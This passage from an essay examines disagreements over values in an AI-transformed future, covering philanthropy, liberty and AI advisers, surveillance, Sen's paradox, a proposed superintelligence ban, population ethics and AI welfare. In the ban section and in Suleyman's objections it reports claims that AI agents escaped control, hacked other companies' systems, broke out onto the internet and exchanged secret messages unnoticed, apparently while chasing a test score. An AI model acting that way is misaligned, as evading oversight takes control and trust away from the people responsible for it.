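where c is what she spends on herself and g is what she gives away, both in millions of dollars. Another million spent on herself adds about 10/c, and another million given away adds 1, so she stops spending on herself when c reaches 10. With $20 million a year she gives away half, and with $10 billion she gives away 99.9%.

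Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without touching the principal, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. Within rich countries, the share people give seems to vary little with wealth, and may even fall as wealth rises.

The model fails if selfish wants don't run out. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies the way a collector wants stamps. He might also want more monuments than his rival, a positional want with no upper limit. Advanced technology would give people many more selfish ways to spend a fortune.

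The 6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. One year's giving may not reflect the plans of people who intend to leave most of their fortune to charity when they die. Founders also hold much of their wealth in company shares, and selling them would mean giving up control. Someone who thinks her money will do more good later has a reason to invest it now. Even so, if the argument were right, most of these people's income would already be going to others, and delayed giving would have to be very large to make up the difference.

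Altruists might also come to own more of the world's wealth because they are patient. Someone who reinvests a whole 5% return each year will have 131 times as much after a century, while someone who spends half the return will have 12 times as much. But misers and religious zealots can be just as patient. Forethought also points out that the most important decisions may come long before compound growth has made much difference. Overall, it expects people to spend a larger share of resources on altruism in the future, but not necessarily a majority.

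Generous people would also disagree about where the money should go. One billionaire might pay for hospitals, another for missionaries and a third for the welfare of wild animals, and each might think the other two were wasting their money.

Still, even a small share of a vast fortune could do a lot. If billionaires' investment income rose a hundredfold and they went on giving 6% of it, they would give about $5 trillion a year. That is roughly $600 for every person alive today, or far more per person if it all went to the poorest. Someone who only wants everyone to have enough might be content with this, as long as the donors chose to give the money to those who need it. An egalitarian would object that the donors had kept the other 94% and that everyone else's share depended on their goodwill.

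## Freedom, safety and control

A family that lives on a billionaire's gifts may have everything it needs and still depend on his goodwill. Some people would call the family unfree even if he never asked for anything in return. Advanced AI could put whole societies in a similar position, since a system that can keep people healthy and safe could also run much of their lives. How much of this control people should accept depends partly on what freedom is.

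### An adviser that is usually right

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference, from positive liberty, or self-mastery. A person has more negative liberty the more she can do without others stopping her, and she has positive liberty when she determines how she lives. A compulsive gambler whom nobody prevents from quitting has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty.

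Suppose Nora, a nursing student, plans to leave her course and open a café with a friend. Her AI adviser predicts that she would regret it. It doesn't lie to her or hide anything, but it raises the subject when she is rested, mentions the rent before the charming location, and introduces her to a nurse she is sure to like. She stays on the course. Five years later, she reads a full record of how the adviser influenced her and is glad that it did.

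Nora kept her negative liberty because the café was open to her throughout. She would have lost some if the adviser had deleted her friend's messages.

It is harder to say whether Nora has kept her positive liberty. Perhaps the adviser helped her act on her considered wishes instead of a passing mood, so she governs her life better than before. Or perhaps the adviser governed her, since it chose the outcome and knew how to lead her to it. Berlin distrusted the first answer because if a person's "real" self is the one that would choose wisely, a ruler who claims to know what is wise can force her to do it and call the result her freedom. An AI adviser might actually know what Nora would endorse, which makes the first answer more tempting than it was when Berlin wrote in 1958, but she would still not have directed her own choice.

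The economist Amartya Sen (1999) makes a related distinction between two aspects of liberty. The opportunity aspect is that liberty can help people get what they would choose in their private lives. The process aspect is that it can leave them in charge of the choice, whatever they end up with. The adviser gave Nora more of the first and less of the second. Sen thinks both matter and have to be weighed against each other.

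John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty gives a reason to let Nora make her own mistakes. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, reads Mill as holding that people develop better preferences by choosing for themselves, and that new preferences are better if someone who has had both sets prefers the new one. For example, Socrates may be less contented than a fool, but he would not change places with him. Nora's approval doesn't pass this test, because she has never run a café.

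Better information could settle part of this dispute, such as whether people who rely on advisers become worse at making decisions. Even if they don't, one person may think Nora's good outcome is what counts, while another thinks she should have been left to find her own way. A republican, in the philosophical sense, would ask whether anyone has the power to interfere with her as they please. On that view, Nora is unfree if the adviser's maker could change the adviser's aims at will, however good the advice has been.

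Most Americans will use AI but do not want it to make final decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Some 72% had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these, between 45% and 54% said AI should not be used at all. More people would let AI help with the decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

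Some of these people may think AI makes too many mistakes, and a good enough record could change their minds. Others may think a prisoner is owed a hearing by a human, however accurate AI is. The questions do not separate the two groups. Using AI every day doesn't seem to remove the worry, since 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. It had not taught people much about AI either. Daily users judged 49% of twelve statements about AI correctly, against 48% for everyone, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

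### The frontier between liberty and security

Privacy and security often conflict. Economists picture such a conflict as a frontier, the set of combinations in which a society can't have more of one without giving up some of the other. A society can also fall short of the frontier, for instance if its police read everyone's letters without catching any criminals, and reform can then give it more of both.

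Suppose that the yearly chance of a disastrous attack is 4% without monitoring, and that monitoring a share m of private messages reduces it to 4% × (1 − m)². Monitoring half of all messages then leaves a risk of 1%. Suppose also that an AI system can read the messages and show officers only the suspicious ones, which halves the privacy lost for each message monitored. Monitoring 75% of messages with this system reduces privacy as much as monitoring 37.5% did before, so the society has more privacy than when officers monitored half, and its risk falls from 1% to 0.25%.

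It could also take the whole improvement as safety, or as privacy. The technology doesn't determine which, because that depends on what people want. Let w be the yearly risk, in percentage points, that a person would accept to avoid complete monitoring. If she wants to minimise w × m + R × (1 − m)², her preferred share is

m = 1 − w/(2R),

or zero if that is negative. Here are the choices, under the original technology, of two people who agree about all the risks:

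| Yearly risk without monitoring | Share monitored if w = 2 | Share monitored if w = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 67% | 0% |
| 4% | 75% | 25% |
| 12% | 92% | 75% |

The two people agree when the danger is small and nearly agree when it is large. AI could therefore end their dispute by making attacks less harmful, perhaps through very fast vaccine development. It could also narrow the dispute in a much worse way, by making attacks so easy that even people who love privacy ask for monitoring. Less intrusive monitoring does not end the dispute. For example, if it halves w for both people and R is 4, one wants to monitor 88% of messages and the other 63%.

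They might not even agree that the new system is less intrusive. People who dislike strangers reading their messages benefit when a machine reads them instead, but this doesn't help people who dislike living under anyone with the power to read them.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most extreme argument for giving up privacy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks individuals would have destroyed many cities if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

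Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means a loss at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

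The variety of motives matters because he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. If this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. The system automatically blurs intimate body parts, and the officers themselves are closely monitored.

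In such a world, countries could not simply choose their own points on the frontier. If a state refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy, someone there could start a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, and thinks other states would have grounds for complaint.

He acknowledges that the same system could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone, or make people too cautious to say anything unusual. It might also cut crime and build trust. He doesn't judge whether surveillance would be good overall. He argues only that the hypothesis provides an extra reason for it, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Much of the disagreement is therefore about that probability. But two people who both put it at 10% could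 still disagree about whether to wear the tags.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the forecast. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that the damage small groups can do with guns, germs, hacking or anything else has grown over time. He also worries that extreme cases make for bad policy, as lawyers say they make for bad law. The lack of a visible trend is a good reply to people who think the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single unprecedented invention might not show up in a trend beforehand.

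### Two readers and one book

Surveillance offers people safety in exchange for their freedom. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a conflict involving freedom that arises even when there is no danger.

In his example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it (p), Lewd reads it (l), or nobody does (n). Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

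- Prude: n, p, l
- Lewd: p, l, n

Sen asks society to respect two principles when it ranks the options. Minimal liberalism gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options, such as whether to read a book or leave it unread. The Pareto principle, which Mongin criticised, requires society to prefer whatever everyone prefers. Together they lead to a circle:

1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is up to Lewd, who would rather read it, so l is better than n.
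2. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is up to Prude, who would rather not, so n is better than p.
3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so p is better than l.

So l beats n, n beats p, and p beats l. Whichever option society chooses, one of the two principles ranks another option above it. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both principles for every possible set of preferences without sometimes producing a cycle.

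A superintelligence would find the same circle. The three steps use only the preferences and the two principles, so there is no missing fact or mistake for it to find. Printing more copies wouldn't help, because Prude objects to Lewd enjoying the book. Even a perfect measure of how strongly each of them feels wouldn't settle the matter. Sen argues that a person has a claim to decide what he reads because it is his own affair, whether or not he cares more than his neighbours do.

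Society has to give something up to escape the paradox. One possibility is to disregard "nosy" preferences, those about other people's private lives. The paradox can't arise without them. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would take the book and nobody would object. Sen hoped that people might come to respect each other's private choices, which would remove the conflict by changing their values. A similar proposal is to use the Pareto principle only to choose a code of rights, and then leave people free under that code even when everyone dislikes the result.

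The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested letting people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd gives up her turn, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But once Lewd has given up her turn, Prude would rather leave the book unread than keep his promise, so somebody would have to check that he was reading. An AI system could do this easily, but people who value privacy might think being checked on is worse than the problem it solves.

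Other theorists, following Robert Nozick, treat a right as permission to act instead of power over how society ranks outcomes. Lewd may read the book and Prude may decline to, and the outcome is whatever follows from their choices. This describes everyday liberty better, but Prude and Lewd would still both prefer a different outcome. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2006) notes that versions of the impossibility return even when rights take this form.

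Somebody must also decide who gets which permissions. Suzumura and Yoshihara imagine a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The non-smoker would most like to stay and breathe clean air, but she would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the smoker may smoke freely, he smokes and she leaves. If he needs her permission, she refuses and both stay. Each rule protects somebody's liberty, but the two rules lead to different outcomes even though both people's preferences are the same. Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society first choose the rules democratically, taking into account how people value the rules themselves, and prove that this can work under certain conditions.

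Sen's own solution is to set priorities between personal liberty and the satisfaction of everyone's desires, considering the trade-offs people would accept. Redefining freedom does not avoid the problem. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, shows that republican freedom is vulnerable to a version of the same paradox.

The theorem shows that some sets of preferences produce a cycle, not that most decisions do. But nosy preferences are common in arguments about AI. Huberman, for example, does not want other people to replace human contact with AI companions, even if they enjoy it. A superintelligence could tell him and the users what they would lose under each way of avoiding the cycle, but they would still have to decide which way was fair.

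### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would protect safety by limiting the freedom to build AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also have the United States seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

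*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives the sponsors' reasons for the ban. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors think the companies have done little to keep their promise to stop if their systems outgrew their safeguards. Sanders adds that the public, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs", should determine humanity's future.

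Some critics object to the bill's definition of superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower threshold than far surpassing the best humans at nearly everything. The announcement also lists dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors could respond by raising the threshold, but people would then disagree about where to set it.

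Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, expects China to ignore any such ban, which would leave American companies behind and the United States with weaker cyberdefences. He would enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and add narrow rules where those laws fall short. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* treats the dangers as serious but warns against giving the federal government so much power over AI, partly because politics might influence how it used that power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) is closer to the sponsors. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

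| Argument | Made by | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can't control what they are building | Sen. Bernie Sanders’ office | Present fact and forecast |
| The public should decide, not a few companies | Sen. Bernie Sanders’ office | Value |
| The ban would cover AI already in use | Reason | Definition and present fact |
| China would not comply | Raus | Forecast |
| Existing laws and narrow additions are enough | Raus | Causal belief |
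| Politics would distort the agency's decisions | Blaze Media | Forecast |
| A pause may be justified, but not a permanent ban | Marcus | Forecast and value |

Evidence could bear on most of these claims, as in the podcast debates. If inspectors could show that China had stopped too, Raus would lose one of his main arguments, though he also wants AI to keep expanding the economy. The sponsors and Blaze Media seem to share a value, since both fear unaccountable power. They differ over whether companies or the government are more likely to abuse it.

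The word "permanent" is harder to classify as a forecast or a value. The sponsors object to systems that humanity can't fully control, and that objection would no longer apply if researchers learned to control them. A permanent ban therefore makes sense if the sponsors predict that this will never happen, or if they believe people shouldn't build even controllable systems. They might also distrust whoever would decide that the problem was solved.

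The public leans towards the sponsors' side, at least on regulation. Rutgers reports that 59% of respondents in the summer survey wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation can fall far short of a ban, so this result does not measure support for the bill.

The survey also found that Republicans had overtaken Democrats in their trust in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, so many people must want strict rules even though they are confident in AI. The reversal in trust may be due more to the change of president between the surveys than to anything people learned about the technology.

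### Whether prosperity brings agreement about freedom

Disputes like these might become milder if rich and educated societies tend to agree about personal freedom. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development moves people away from obedience to the group and towards self-expression and autonomy. Christian Welzel extended the idea, arguing that wealth and security lead people to adopt "emancipative values", such as tolerance of divorce and homosexuality, which in turn support democracy. If they are right, AI could make societies' values more alike by making every society rich.

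The World Values Survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. In answers to 40 of these questions from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries up to 2022, national averages grew further apart on 27. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

Australia and Pakistan, for example, both became richer between the survey's first round in each country and its latest. Over that time, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

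Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes from 2000 to 2020, with output per person rising from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap between them grew by half.

Inglehart's defenders could reply that countries are going through the same change but some started later. Suppose approval of divorce rises from 10% to 90% over 40 years in two countries, and one starts 20 years after the other. The gap between them grows to 40 points, stays there for 20 years and then closes. Data from only the first 40 years would show divergence followed by no change. The real data look a little like this, since most of the divergence came in the earlier rounds and the spread then levelled off.

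There is also evidence that societies are changing in a common direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about what behaviour is appropriate in everyday situations, and found that norms had loosened. Societies can still diverge if norms loosen faster in some than in others. More educated populations also tend to be culturally closer to the United States, though that does not show that schooling caused the resemblance.

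The reply that some countries are just late starters fits Hong Kong better than Pakistan. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average views in Asia and Africa hardly changed in 40 years, even as many Asian countries became much richer. Expecting convergence there means assuming that a change that has barely begun will eventually follow the Western pattern. Neighbouring countries have become more alike, as have countries with similar religions. Forty questions can't cover everything people value, and the trend could reverse, but so far values have changed differently in different regions as countries have grown richer.

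Rich countries resemble each other more than they resemble poor ones, so if AI made Pakistan as rich as Australia, their values might well move somewhat closer. Each would still have to settle disagreements among its own people. The survey found no general trend towards agreement within countries, and in the United States, positions on political issues became more polarised between 1988 and 2024.

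## What counts as a good outcome

The AI adviser that kept Nora on her nursing course must have used some standard of what makes a life good. Philosophers mostly defend one of three standards. Hedonists think a life is better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. Preference theorists think a life is better the more the person gets what she wants, even if she never finds out, as when she wants her children to do well and they do so after her death. Objective-list theorists think that certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a person's life better whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

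The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would keep a person floating in a tank for life, giving her any experiences she liked and the belief that they were real. Hedonists have little reason to refuse it. A preference theorist would object that someone who wants to climb Everest would only think she had climbed it, and an objective-list theorist would add that she would have no real friends in the machine. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% would stay out and 13% would go in.

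### Where the theories agree, and for how long

The experience machine doesn't exist yet, and on most practical questions the theories recommend nearly the same things. A hedonist supports malaria vaccines because fever and bereavement are painful. A preference theorist supports them because sick people can't do most of what they want to do, and an objective-list theorist supports them because children who die at three never learn to read. The theories also largely agree in supporting schools and higher incomes.

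Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement will weaken as people gain the power to realise each theory. Forethought points out that hedonists and preference theorists both value health only as a means to other things. Once nobody is ill or poor, more medicine and money do little for anyone. Further progress then has to come from the things each theory values for their own sake, which differ between the theories.

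Advanced technology would let people aim much more precisely at a particular good, such as pleasure. When a doctor relieves pain today, hedonists and preference theorists can both approve. A future engineer might design a brain only for maximum pleasure. The person could then live in unchanging bliss and want almost nothing. A hedonist might call this the best life anyone has ever had, while a preference theorist would see someone with almost no preferences left to satisfy.

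Here is how the two might rank the same five improvements:

| Improvement | Hedonist | Preference theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Cure common diseases | 1st | 1st |
| End extreme poverty | 2nd | 2nd |
| Give everyone a good education | 3rd | 3rd |
| Redesign brains for constant bliss | 4th | 5th |
| Help people finish hard projects they care about, even painful ones | 5th | 4th |

A government that made one improvement at a time could please both sides with the first three, but the fourth would disappoint one of them. That side might accept waiting its turn, but if constant bliss came first, people may have no projects left to finish. Forethought compares this to a fork in the road, where taking the path to one side's best future closes off the other's, and acknowledges that the fork could be very far in the future.

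Greater power can also divide people who hold the same theory. If engineers can change what people want, preference theorists have to decide whether to satisfy people's existing wants or give them new ones that are easier to satisfy, such as a desire to count blades of grass.

### People who are soon satisfied

Most people are not pure hedonists, and many would be content with moderate amounts of several goods. For them the argument can run the other way. Suppose Mia gives friendship twice the weight of achievement, and Tom does the reverse. Suppose also that spending x units of resources on a good provides x/(1 + x) of all the value it can ever offer, so that one unit provides half and nine units provide 90%. Each of them would divide the resources differently. This is how close each ideal would come to perfection in Mia's eyes:

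| Total resources | Mia's ideal | Tom's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 46% |
| 20 | 91% | 90% |
| 200 | 99.0% | 98.9% |

Mia and Tom keep the same values, but they have less to argue about as they get richer. If each extra unit of resources were always worth as much as the last, each of them would spend everything on a single good, and Mia would think Tom's ideal half as valuable as her own no matter how rich they became.

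So the argument from growing power is strongest against people whose values have no ceiling. But people can be satisfied with their own lives and still disagree. Mia might want only one garden for herself but still think that a second trillion happy people would be as good as the first. She might also object to the billionth suffering animal as much as to the first. According to Forethought, factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. The model also assumes that one society can contain both goods, but no amount of wealth would let humans both keep control of the world and hand it over to AI.

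Having a ceiling also changes what people think is urgent. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that its future, if it survives, will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. But if Mia thinks an ordinary peaceful and prosperous future would already be 90% as good as the best, then by her estimate certain survival would add 18% and improving the future only 8%. She and MacAskill could agree on every probability and still want to spend money on different things.

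### How many people there should be

On the total view in population ethics, the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. On person-affecting views, a future can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so not creating a happy person does not make the future worse.

One possible future has 10 billion people whose lives are each worth 90, and another has 2 trillion people whose lives are each worth 1, just good enough to be worth living. Total well-being is 900 billion in the first and 2 trillion in the second, so the second is better on the total view. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Person-affecting views avoid it, because the absence of trillions of others harms nobody in the first future.

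But these views have trouble with other cases. Suppose governments rush AI development and the world is polluted in 2200 as a result. Their policy also affects who meets whom and when couples have children, so nobody alive in 2200 would have existed under a more careful policy. If those people's lives are still worth living, the rush has harmed none of them, which few people are willing to accept. Better reasoning can show everyone what each view implies, but people who find different implications intolerable will reject different views.

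Forethought gives the example of the United States, which would now have more than a billion people if fertility there had never fallen below four children per woman. On the total view, small families have arguably caused an enormous loss of wellbeing, while on a person-affecting view nobody has lost anything. Hardly anyone campaigns about this loss. Past moral progress often came from mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which people who never exist cannot do.

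Some of this dispute arises because people picture different futures. In a 2019 paper, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare a world without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and one in which it kills everyone. On the total view, going from 80% dead to everyone dead is a far greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead, because it removes all later generations. Only about a quarter of participants agreed when given no further information, but about three-quarters did when told to assume that a surviving humanity would have a very long and extremely good future.

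In a 2022 paper on nine experiments with 5,776 people, Caviola and three colleagues found that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Participants cared about both the total and the average level of wellbeing. Some even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Participants favoured a higher total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect. This is some evidence that reflection moves people's views in the same direction, but reflecting for a few minutes in an online experiment is very different from idealised reflection.

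### AI successors

AI could add far more minds to the world than human births ever will, and some technologists think those minds should take over. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans against digital minds. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and writes that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life.

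If AI systems entirely replaced people and felt nothing, a hedonist would see no value in that future, however much science the systems did. Someone who values the growth of intelligence for its own sake might still consider it good. If the systems were very happy, that future might be better than any human one on the total view.

It also matters how people disappeared. Almost everyone would object if the AI systems had killed them. If people instead had fewer children over three centuries, no one would have been harmed, on a person-affecting view. Many people would still feel that something irreplaceable had been lost, much as one can regret the death of a language even though the last speakers' grandchildren are happy speaking another. No discovery about AI consciousness would address that feeling, because it concerns the survival of humanity.

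MacAskill counts a takeover by AI with the wrong goals as a near-total loss. But he allows that humanity's successors could reach a near-best future if AI systems ran society, found the right moral view and acted on it, so he objects to the goals such systems might have. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, by contrast, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft AI, argues that AIs are hollow tools that follow human instructions, and that they must remain so if humanity is to flourish.

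The closest thing to a test of public opinion is a May 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). It asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults to consider an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Strong majorities of both groups said such a system should have responsibilities, such as honesty and accountability for its actions. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, political rights such as voting, and rights to energy and self-development, and people who would deny a conscious AI a vote are unlikely to want it to succeed humanity.

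Still, this judgment may depend on factual beliefs as well as values. About 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and proof that such systems were harmless might make some people more generous toward them.

### Anthropic, Suleyman and AI welfare

People also disagree about whether today's AI systems have interests that count. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules against abusive behaviour toward its models, which took effect on November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that the rules ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. The rules are not aimed at frustrated users, writers with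 dark themes or researchers testing the models. The main penalty is that Claude ends the conversation.

Anthropic has not said that Claude can suffer. When it first let some models end abusive conversations, in August 2025, it said it was "highly uncertain" about their moral status and described the feature as a precaution with few drawbacks, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*. As with insurance, a precaution can be worthwhile even if the harm it guards against is unlikely. If stopping a cruel user does 1 unit of harm and the cruelty would do 1,000 units to a being that can suffer, a rule against cruelty to AI is worth having whenever the chance that the AI can suffer is above 0.1%. Giving AI systems legal rights would have far greater drawbacks, so the same person might support the rule and oppose the rights without changing her estimate of that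 chance.

Suleyman rejects even the ban's premise. When asked whether Microsoft would protect its models' feelings in this way, he answered "No. Not while I'm around", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). His essay makes several quite different kinds of objections.

He thinks Anthropic's reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign of an inner life. He is right that such statements are very weak evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic interviewed its retiring model Claude Opus 3 about its preferences, then gave it a blog because it said it wanted to go on sharing its thoughts. That stated wish may reflect little more than its training. But denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be equally weak evidence,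 so the objection leaves open whether Claude has an inner life.

He also objects that Anthropic encourages Claude to behave like a person, with values and curiosity about its own existence, which makes it look as if it had a self to protect. This could mislead users. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) describes an "AI torture chamber" project whose chatbots produced desperate pleas, including one about pain "in the hollow of my ribs". Since a chatbot has no ribs, the phrase shows how much of such language comes from human writing.

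Suleyman's biological argument is that consciousness probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, and that language models have no bodies to keep alive. Many philosophers think instead that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. Suleyman concedes that the science is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that AIs do not suffer. More research could narrow this part of the dispute.

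The last objection, from Suleyman, is that a system that believes it has rights may be impossible to contain. He points to the OpenAI agents that broke out onto the internet and asks readers to imagine that they had also felt unfairly imprisoned. By his own account, though, those agents were only trying to get a high score on a test, so AI systems can become dangerous without believing they have rights. Such a belief might still make things worse, but that has no bearing on whether AI systems can suffer. Someone could accept that they might be able to suffer and still think it reckless to tell them so.

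Anthropic could adopt Suleyman's remedies and still keep its ban on cruelty, which leaves the two some room for agreement. Mint's *'Will have disastrous impact on humanity'* reports that he wants developers to keep speculation about an AI's inner life out of its training, assess the question separately, and publish the results for public review.

People deciding how to treat AI could make the mistake of ignoring real suffering or of protecting machines that feel nothing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who wants to extend moral consideration to all potentially sentient beings, with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who recognises both dangers but concentrates on the second. Seth worries about wasted resources, distressed or exploited users and weaker control over AI. Two people who agree on the probability of AI consciousness could still disagree about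 which mistake is worse.

A finding that AI can suffer would also leave open how many sufferers there are. The philosopher David Chalmers has raised the concern that a single widely used model may be many beings. If a model is holding a million conversations at once, someone who holds the total view would need to know whether to count one mind or a million.

### What people believe about AI consciousness

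Researchers and the public had similar expectations in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. These are the median answers:

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Confidence needed to give an AI some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

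Taken at face value, these answers suggest that respondents would give the AI of 2024 no moral consideration, but would be close to the threshold for doing so by 2100. The medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person. But they show how unusual Anthropic's policy is, since Anthropic is acting on a possibility that most people would want to be much surer of first. Both groups thought there was only a 60% chance that people would be able to tell whether an AI had subjective experience, so the evidence may never be strong enough to meet everyone's threshold.

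Other surveys suggest that many people already see minds in AI. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a representative survey in which around 20% of US adults judged sentient AI to exist already. TechSpot mentions a 2024 University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans in which 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so. "Some degree" is easier to agree to than a plain yes, which may explain much of the difference. *AI and Consciousness* warns that public opinion may shift enough to change society without any scientific evidence that AI is conscious. The dispute would then end because people had grown used to AI, regardless of which side was right.

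Dreksler and colleagues also asked the public and researchers what should follow if an AI did have subjective experience. Even with that fact assumed, respondents disagreed. Both groups were split over whether to protect such a system's welfare for its own sake. They supported protecting it about as much as protecting businesses, and far less than protecting animals or the environment. Among the public, 41% said developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed, while among researchers 17% said never and 59% disagreed.

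Even if people knew everything about an AI's inner life, they would still disagree about what makes a life good. Forethought points out that developers could design digital minds that willingly serve people, enjoy it and never complain. A hedonist would think these minds have good lives because they are happy, and a preference theorist would agree because their preferences are satisfied. Someone who counts autonomy as an objective good would consider them slaves despite their contentment.

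### Viatopia

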